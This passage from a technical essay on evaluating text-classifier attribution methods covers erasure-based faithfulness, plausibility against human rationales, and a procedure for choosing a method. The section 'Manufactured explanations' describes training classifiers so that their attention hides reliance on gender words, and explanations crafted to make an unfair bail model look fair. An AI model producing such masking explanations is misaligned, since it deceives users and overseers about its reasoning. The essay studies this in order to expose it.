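Occlusion's score for a word equals the comprehensiveness of removing only that word, provided both use the same placeholder and explain the same output. No other method can then pick a single word with higher comprehensiveness than the one occlusion ranks first. For the same reason, occlusion would score a perfect 1 on the leave-one-out correlation in the ferret library. Occlusion would produce heat-map P above for that model, which is why the heat-map's infidelity is zero.

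P also shows the limit of this advantage, since it does worst of the three when two words are deleted at once. LIME and Shapley value sampling remove many words together when they compute their scores, so their advantage probably extends to deletions of more words. Integrated Gradients can have the same advantage if its baseline is the mask token that the erasure test inserts.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are also easy to optimize directly, so a method's score partly reflects how directly it was optimized for them. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics (2022)* proves that both metrics depend only on how an explanation ranks the words, and that the total is a sum over the successive sets of top-ranked words. A 20-word sentence has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible rankings, but because of the sum, a program can build good ones step by step and keep only the few with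 the best running totals. Hase and colleagues also searched for explanations that score well. When every method could run the model equally often, their parallel local search was the only one that consistently beat a random search, and it led the next best method by as much as 17 points on comprehensiveness.

Neither paper measured how much a perturbation method gains when the test uses the same replacement. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* does show that the choice of replacement can affect a method's results. For BERT on SST-2, LIME's precision on the shortcut that needs a second token was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. The researchers suspect that BERT handles the unknown-word token better because it was exposed to that token during fine-tuning.

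An evaluator can measure the advantage by crossing the replacements. Let $C_{m,t}$ be the comprehensiveness of heat-maps that the method computed with replacement $m$, when the test uses replacement $t$. With masking ($M$) and deletion ($D$), the gain from matching is

$$\text{gain}=\tfrac12\big[(C_{M,M}-C_{D,M})+(C_{D,D}-C_{M,D})\big]$$

Suppose LIME scores 0.40 on a masking test if it also used masking to compute its heat-maps, and 0.32 if it used deletion. On a deletion test, it scores 0.38 if it used deletion and 0.30 if it used masking. Using the same replacement as the test raises its score by 0.08 on either test. Each comparison holds the test fixed, so the result is not affected if one replacement lowers the probabilities more than the other. If a gradient method scored 0.36 on the masking test, it would score below LIME only because LIME used the same mask.

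A built-in advantage for some methods on the faithfulness test can make the two scores look closer or further apart, depending on whether those methods are also plausible. In Lu and Ma's study, perturbation methods led on both tests, so such an advantage could have made the scores look closer than they are. On HateXplain, an advantage for LIME would have made them look further apart, because attention was the more plausible method for ordinary BERT.

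### The causes and their checks

Several of these causes can act on the same data. The easiest checks are to run the model on blank texts, change the replacement and add more faithfulness measures, since none of these needs new training or annotation. Planting features requires training new models, and re-marking requires people, so an evaluator may reasonably leave both until the other checks are done and the disagreement remains.

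| Cause | Sign in the data | Check | Effect on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses a shortcut | The same odd words rank first in many texts with one label, and erasing them changes the output | Plant a known feature, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the method finds it | The separation is real |
| Human rationales are incomplete, redundant or disputed | Top words that nobody marked look like good evidence; the human rationales score poorly on erasure | Ask annotators about the unmarked words; train a model on the rationales alone | Looks larger than it is |
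| Erased texts are unlike the training data | Erasure scores shift between training runs or between deleting and masking | Compare outputs on blank texts; train on incomplete copies; use soft erasure with a fixed amount of text | Usually looks larger than it is |
| Faithfulness measures contradict each other | The correlation with plausibility changes sign or size with the measure | Report a measure of each kind of claim | Either way, depending on the measure |
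| The method and the test share a replacement | Perturbation methods lose ground when the test uses another replacement | Cross the replacements and compute the gain from matching | Looks smaller if the perturbation methods are also the plausible ones, larger if not |

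## How to choose an attribution method

Many developers choose an attribution method because its heat-maps look right. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI means explainable AI) cites a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% of whom chose by plausibility. Researchers often rely on plausibility too. The paper also cites the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which covered 181 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and evaluated it quantitatively. Of these, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The review warns that reasonable-looking examples establish only "face-validity", and that researchers should not confuse plausibility with correctness.

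### The argument against choosing by looks

The argument against this habit has four steps:

1. A developer wants an explanation because they don't know which words the model used.
2. A plausibility score measures how closely a heat-map matches the words people would use.
3. A close match is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses those words too.
4. Whether the model uses them is what the developer wanted to find out.

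A developer who picks the most plausible method assumes that the classifier relies on the same words a person would, which is what the attribution was meant to check. In the invented film review, the classifier relied on the director's name, but the more plausible heat-map left the name out.

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking rests on the same reasoning. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that if plausibility is the goal, a system does well by convincing people, whether or not its prediction is correct or its explanation faithful. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

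*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an extreme case from image classification. An edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture, can produce a convincing "explanation" without using the classifier at all. A score based on people's prior knowledge of what matters in a picture can't detect this, because that knowledge is independent of the model.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against several reasons people give for using plausibility. One is that people judge each other's explanations by whether they sound reasonable, so it seems natural to judge a model's the same way. Comparing a model with people makes sense for predictions, because the model is supposed to reproduce human labels. But an explanation is supposed to report how the model decided, so a human rationale is the wrong standard for it.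 The paper compares an attribution method to a microscope, whose quality does not depend on what is on the slide.

When someone compares two models using the same attribution method, plausible heat-maps can show that a model has learned the features people use. A developer choosing a method is comparing several methods on one model, so any difference in plausibility comes from the methods and reveals nothing about what the model learned.

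People also tend to assume that a convincing explanation means the prediction is correct. The researchers tested this in earlier work on two medical imaging tasks and found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

The paper's argument about transparency is weaker. In its causal diagram, the plausibility score depends on the explanation and the human rationale, and the faithfulness score depends on the explanation and the model. The two scores are therefore independent once the explanation is fixed, and the paper concludes that plausibility cannot indicate transparency. This assumes that the model and the human rationale have no other connection, but classifiers usually learn from labels that people chose for reasons like those in the rationales. A developer also compares many different heat-maps, and the two scores can rise together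 across them, as they did in most of the 2020 benchmark.

### When agreement with people is evidence

The best reply to the argument relies on this connection between models and people. If someone has already shown that a model uses the words people mark, the human rationale is close to the correct explanation, and a method that misses those words is probably unfaithful. Lu and Ma found that the words GPT-4 chose strongly affected BERT's output, which suggests that some classifiers come close to meeting this condition.

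A developer has to test the model to learn whether it uses the words people marked. The developer can mask those words in each text and check whether the output changes more than when the same number of random words are masked. But this check measures only the average effect across texts. A model that uses the marked words in 95% of medical notes and the name of the hospital in the other 5% would pass easily. For this model, an attribution method that always agreed with people would be wrong on that 5%, where the developer most needs the explanation to be right. The developer can also run the same erasure test on the words each heat-map highlights, with little extra work.

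Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, give nearly the opposite advice. They compared the word rankings of seven explanation methods and found mostly disagreement, especially on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For example, the average Kendall coefficient between LIME and DeepLIFT ranged from 0.003 to 0.153 across the five datasets. They reasonably conclude that agreement with another method is a poor test of an explanation. They suggest trying several methods and having people decide which explanations align with human intuition for the use at hand. But if the rankings differ this much, at most a few of the methods can be faithful, and intuition alone can't identify them.

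### What users gain from convincing explanations

The other reply is that an explanation is useless if its reader can't follow it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, though it also requires explanations to be faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that its users in a care setting wanted concrete examples linked to their work and never asked how the algorithm worked. It also acknowledges that loosening the link to the algorithm risks inaccurate explanations.

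An implausible explanation can still be understandable. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a classifier that tells bees from flies, whose heat-map highlights the flower instead of the insect. With the heat-map alone, the viewer has to guess which feature the model used. A caption that names the flower helps the viewer understand how the model decided and that it decided badly. Word heat-maps need captions less, since a reader who sees "Spielberg" shaded already knows which feature it is.

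Whether plausible explanations improve decisions is a separate question. The paper's main theorem concerns a simple setting in which a person either accepts the model's answer or relies on their own judgment. Let $a_M$ be the model's accuracy, $a_H$ the person's, $t$ the chance that the person accepts a correct answer from the model, and $f$ the chance that they accept a wrong one. If the person is equally accurate on the texts the model gets right and those it gets wrong, the accuracy of the two together is

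$$a_T = t\,a_M + a_H\big[(1-t)\,a_M + (1-f)(1-a_M)\big]$$

Convincing heat-maps help only if they are less convincing when the model is wrong. If they are equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, then $t=f$ and the formula reduces to $t\,a_M+(1-t)\,a_H$, a weighted average that can't exceed the better of the two accuracies. With $a_M=0.8$, $a_H=0.7$ and $t=f=0.9$, the team scores 0.79, slightly worse than the model alone. If the person accepted only half of the wrong answers, the team would score about 0.85, more than either alone.

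There is some evidence that people accept answers with convincing heat-maps. The researchers reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with a model's grade and heat-map. The surgeons rated how well each heat-map matched their own judgment, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it didn't. Agreement doesn't always mean acceptance, because a surgeon may have reached the same grade alone. Surgeons who already agreed with the model may also have rated its heat-map more generously.

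The researchers also compared 16 attribution methods on a tumour classifier, measuring plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the tumour. Methods with higher average plausibility more often gave convincing heat-maps for predictions that were probably wrong. Much of this is arithmetic, because a method that raises plausibility for all predictions also raises it for mistakes. Some of these heat-maps may even be faithful, if the model used the tumour region but graded the tumour wrongly, and choosing a faithful method would not prevent that kind of error.

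*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen et al., 2021) tested attribution maps more directly, by measuring how well people classified images with them. The maps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the maps did worse together with the model than the model did alone. Automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and the model did together. A user-facing product therefore needs its own user test, whatever scores its attribution method gets.

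*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) includes a small study on text that shows how agreement with human rationales can mislead users. Five annotators saw 50 film-review sentences with highlighted words and guessed which sentiment the model had predicted. Two systems matched the human rationales almost equally well on the test set, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.856 and 0.858, but annotators guessed correctly 41.2% of the time with one and 83.6% with the other. A third system had an area of only 0.504, yet annotators still guessed correctly 80.8% of the time.

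The system with 41.2% often highlighted the evidence for the correct label while predicting the opposite one, as when it predicted "positive" for "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description". Yet its users were more confident in their guesses than users of the other systems. The result is probably exaggerated. Annotators who usually recognise the right sentiment can fall below 50% only if the model was wrong on most of the 50 sentences, but it was right on 81% of the full test set. Agreement between annotators was also low. Still, a plausibility score based on the correct label can't detect this failure, so an evaluator who wants to help users understand the model has to ask them about its predictions, including the wrong ones.

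### Manufactured explanations

If people accept convincing explanations, someone with something to hide has a reason to produce them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to hide the words they relied on. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender even more predictive. They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

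$$R=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha_{\text{forbidden}})$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{forbidden}}$ is the total attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.". The penalty grows with it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In a recurrent network, the gender words received 50.3% of the attention without the penalty and 0.08% with it. Accuracy was 96.4% in both cases, while a network trained on biographies without gender words reached 93.3%, so the penalised network was almost certainly still using them. Its recurrent connections had probably carried the information to neighbouring words, which the network could attend to without penalty.

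The method doesn't always work. When the forbidden words made up the entire film review, which was followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, a simple network under the strongest penalty fell from 70.7% accuracy to 48.4%, about chance. In the occupation task, where the method did work, participants who saw the altered attention maps wrongly believed that the classifiers ignored gender.

An erasure test would probably expose this deception, because masking the gender words should change the output more than masking some of the words that attention highlights. The deception would raise a plausibility score, because annotators asked to mark evidence that someone is a surgeon would not normally mark "he".

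Making a deceptive explanation does not require training. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) starts from the explanation people expect, then overstates, understates or omits some features. This is simpler than building a false explanation from scratch, and the result is convincing because it stays close to what the reader expected. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes an experiment in which 47 law students came to trust an unfair model for bail decisions more after seeing explanations that made it look fair.

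### Training for both scores at once

A developer who controls the training can try to raise both scores. Chan and colleagues train a classifier together with an extractor, a second network that scores the words. The total loss is

$$\text{label loss}+w_f\times\text{faithfulness loss}+w_p\times\text{plausibility loss}$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, the faithfulness term, combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the third rewards scores that match human rationales. The weights $w_f$ and $w_p$ set how much the second and third terms count. When the extractor is a separate network, the faithfulness term does not change it, because gradients can't pass through the step that picks the top-scored words. The extractor learns to mark words as annotators would, and the faithfulness term then trains the classifier to depend on those words.

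The table compares, on five datasets, this version with one that drops the faithfulness term. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Task performance is accuracy for SST and CoS-E, and macro F1 for the other three.

| Data | Plausibility (precision-recall area), without → with | Comprehensiveness, without → with | Task performance (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.844 → 0.858 | 0.142 → 0.319 | 94.9 → 93.8 |
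| Film reviews | 0.943 → 0.937 | 0.024 → 0.283 | 95.8 → 94.3 |
| CoS-E | 0.761 → 0.764 | 0.180 → 0.293 | 64.1 → 62.5 |
| MultiRC | 0.718 → 0.719 | 0.127 → 0.135 | 69.9 → 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | 0.879 → 0.870 | 0.311 → 0.335 | 90.8 → 90.5 |

Raising faithfulness changed plausibility by less than 0.02 in either direction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency improved on all five datasets, though by very little on some. However, task performance fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

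It is harder to tell whether raising plausibility lowers faithfulness. A version that trained the classifier for faithfulness alone, with Integrated Gradients as the explanation, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.505 on both the film reviews and MultiRC. The version in the table reached 0.283 and 0.135, so raising plausibility may reduce faithfulness on long texts. But the gap could also come from the different kinds of explanation the two versions use. When Chan and colleagues added the plausibility term to the Integrated Gradients version, its plausibility rose on only one dataset, and only slightly, so we can't tell from that comparison either.

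Their results also suggest that a classifier can learn to make almost any words look faithful. On SST, they trained one classifier to depend on the human rationales and another to depend on the words that the annotators had not marked. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 for the first and 0.242 for the second, compared with 0.171 for random importance scores and 0.119 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary classifier. An erasure score used in training is therefore no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs another faithfulness test, such as planted features.

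Another option is to give the classifier only the explanation as input. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) first train an ordinary model and score its words by attention or gradients. An extractor keeps the top-scored words, and a separate classifier is trained on those words alone and predicts from them. The words shown to the user are therefore this classifier's entire input, even if the original scores were unfaithful. However, the extractor can still access the whole text, so its choice of words may reflect things the user can't see. Accuracy can also be lower. In Chan and colleagues' tests, a variant of this design scored 78.8% on SST, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary classifier.

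Both approaches produce a new classifier. They do not help someone who needs to explain a classifier that is already in use.

### A selection procedure

For an existing classifier, the developer can let faithfulness decide first and use plausibility only to choose between methods that the erasure test can't separate:

1. Run the erasure test on the classifier itself, for every method and for random orderings. Drop any method that does not beat random by more than the measurement error.
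2. Find the best remaining faithfulness score, and keep every method within the error of it.
3. Among those, choose the method with the highest plausibility score.

The table shows invented scores for three methods. The error is 0.03, and higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Plausibility (MAP) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.33 |
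| Random | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Step 1 eliminates A because it beats random on comprehensiveness by only 0.01, which is less than the error. A developer choosing by plausibility alone would have picked A, which has the highest MAP. B and C beat random by 0.24 and 0.26, so they remain. In step 2, C scores best, but B is only 0.02 behind, so they count as tied. Step 3 selects B because its MAP is 0.55 and C's is 0.40.

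The error should reflect how much the difference between two methods varies over the texts. Let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of that difference and $N$ the number of texts. A rough 95% margin is

$$\text{error}=1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N}$$

With $s_d=0.30$ and 400 texts, this gives an error of 0.03. With 4,000 texts the error would be about 0.01, and C would win because B's gap of 0.02 would exceed it. If the developer would accept a loss of 0.02 in comprehensiveness for a much more readable heatmap, they should set that margin before looking at the scores. With very few texts the error could exceed 0.26, and no method would beat random by more than the error. The developer should then collect more texts instead of falling back on plausibility.

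Testing more methods makes it more likely that a useless one passes by chance. If ten useless methods each have a 2.5% chance of beating random by more than the error, and their results are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one does. Retesting the best-scoring method on new texts guards against this. The developer should also check that masking the whole text changes the output, and repeat step 1 with both deletion and masking.

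The scores have to come from the developer's own classifier because rankings do not transfer reliably. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* found only a moderate correlation between the average plausibility of 12 methods on a brain-tumour task and on a knee-lesion task.

Averaging the scores would be simpler, but as with the five-property average in the 2020 benchmark, a method with poor faithfulness can still rank high. Chan and colleagues rate 16 methods by the mean of three rescaled scores, for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. On the film reviews, their version without the faithfulness term has the worst faithfulness score of all 16 but still ranks third overall. Step 1 is meant to prevent this.

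When two methods are equally faithful by every available measure, a good way to choose is to take Neely and colleagues' advice and ask the intended users which heat-maps they can follow. This is probably better than using MAP. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a single human explanation ignores valid alternatives in ambiguous or subjective tasks. If a developer uses MAP to break a tie, comparing against several annotators' rationales for each text would make it fairer. A developer who only wants to debug the classifier can skip step 3 and use the most faithful method, which here is C.

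### The four combinations of scores

In the table, a score is high if it beats the random baseline by more than the error, and low if it does not.

| Plausibility | Faithfulness | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model relies on words that people accept as evidence | Use the method, and test it with users if they will see it |
| High | Low | The words are convincing, but the model barely depends on them | Do not present them as the reason for a prediction |
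| Low | High | The model relies on words that people did not mark | Look for a shortcut or for evidence the annotators missed |
| Low | Low | The method finds neither people's evidence nor the model's | Drop the method, after checking that the erasure test works |

Method A has high plausibility and low faithfulness, the combination that would mislead the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats this combination as an ethical concern because such explanations could spread false knowledge among users. Method A's highlights may still help someone skim a long document, if the interface labels them as passages worth reading and not as the model's reasons.

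Explanations with high faithfulness but low plausibility are awkward to show to users but useful to a developer. If every method that passes the erasure test has low plausibility, the cause is probably the classifier or the annotations. If only one of those methods has low plausibility, the method itself is a more likely cause, and the developer should check its settings, such as how it reduces each gradient vector to a single number, before looking for a fault in the classifier.

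Both scores are averages over many texts, so a method that scores high on both can still explain a particular prediction badly. When a decision matters, the developer can run the erasure test on that one text and compare the comprehensiveness of the heat-map's highlighted words with that of a few dozen random word sets of the same size. If many of the random sets score as high, the interface should not present the heat-map as the reason for the decision.
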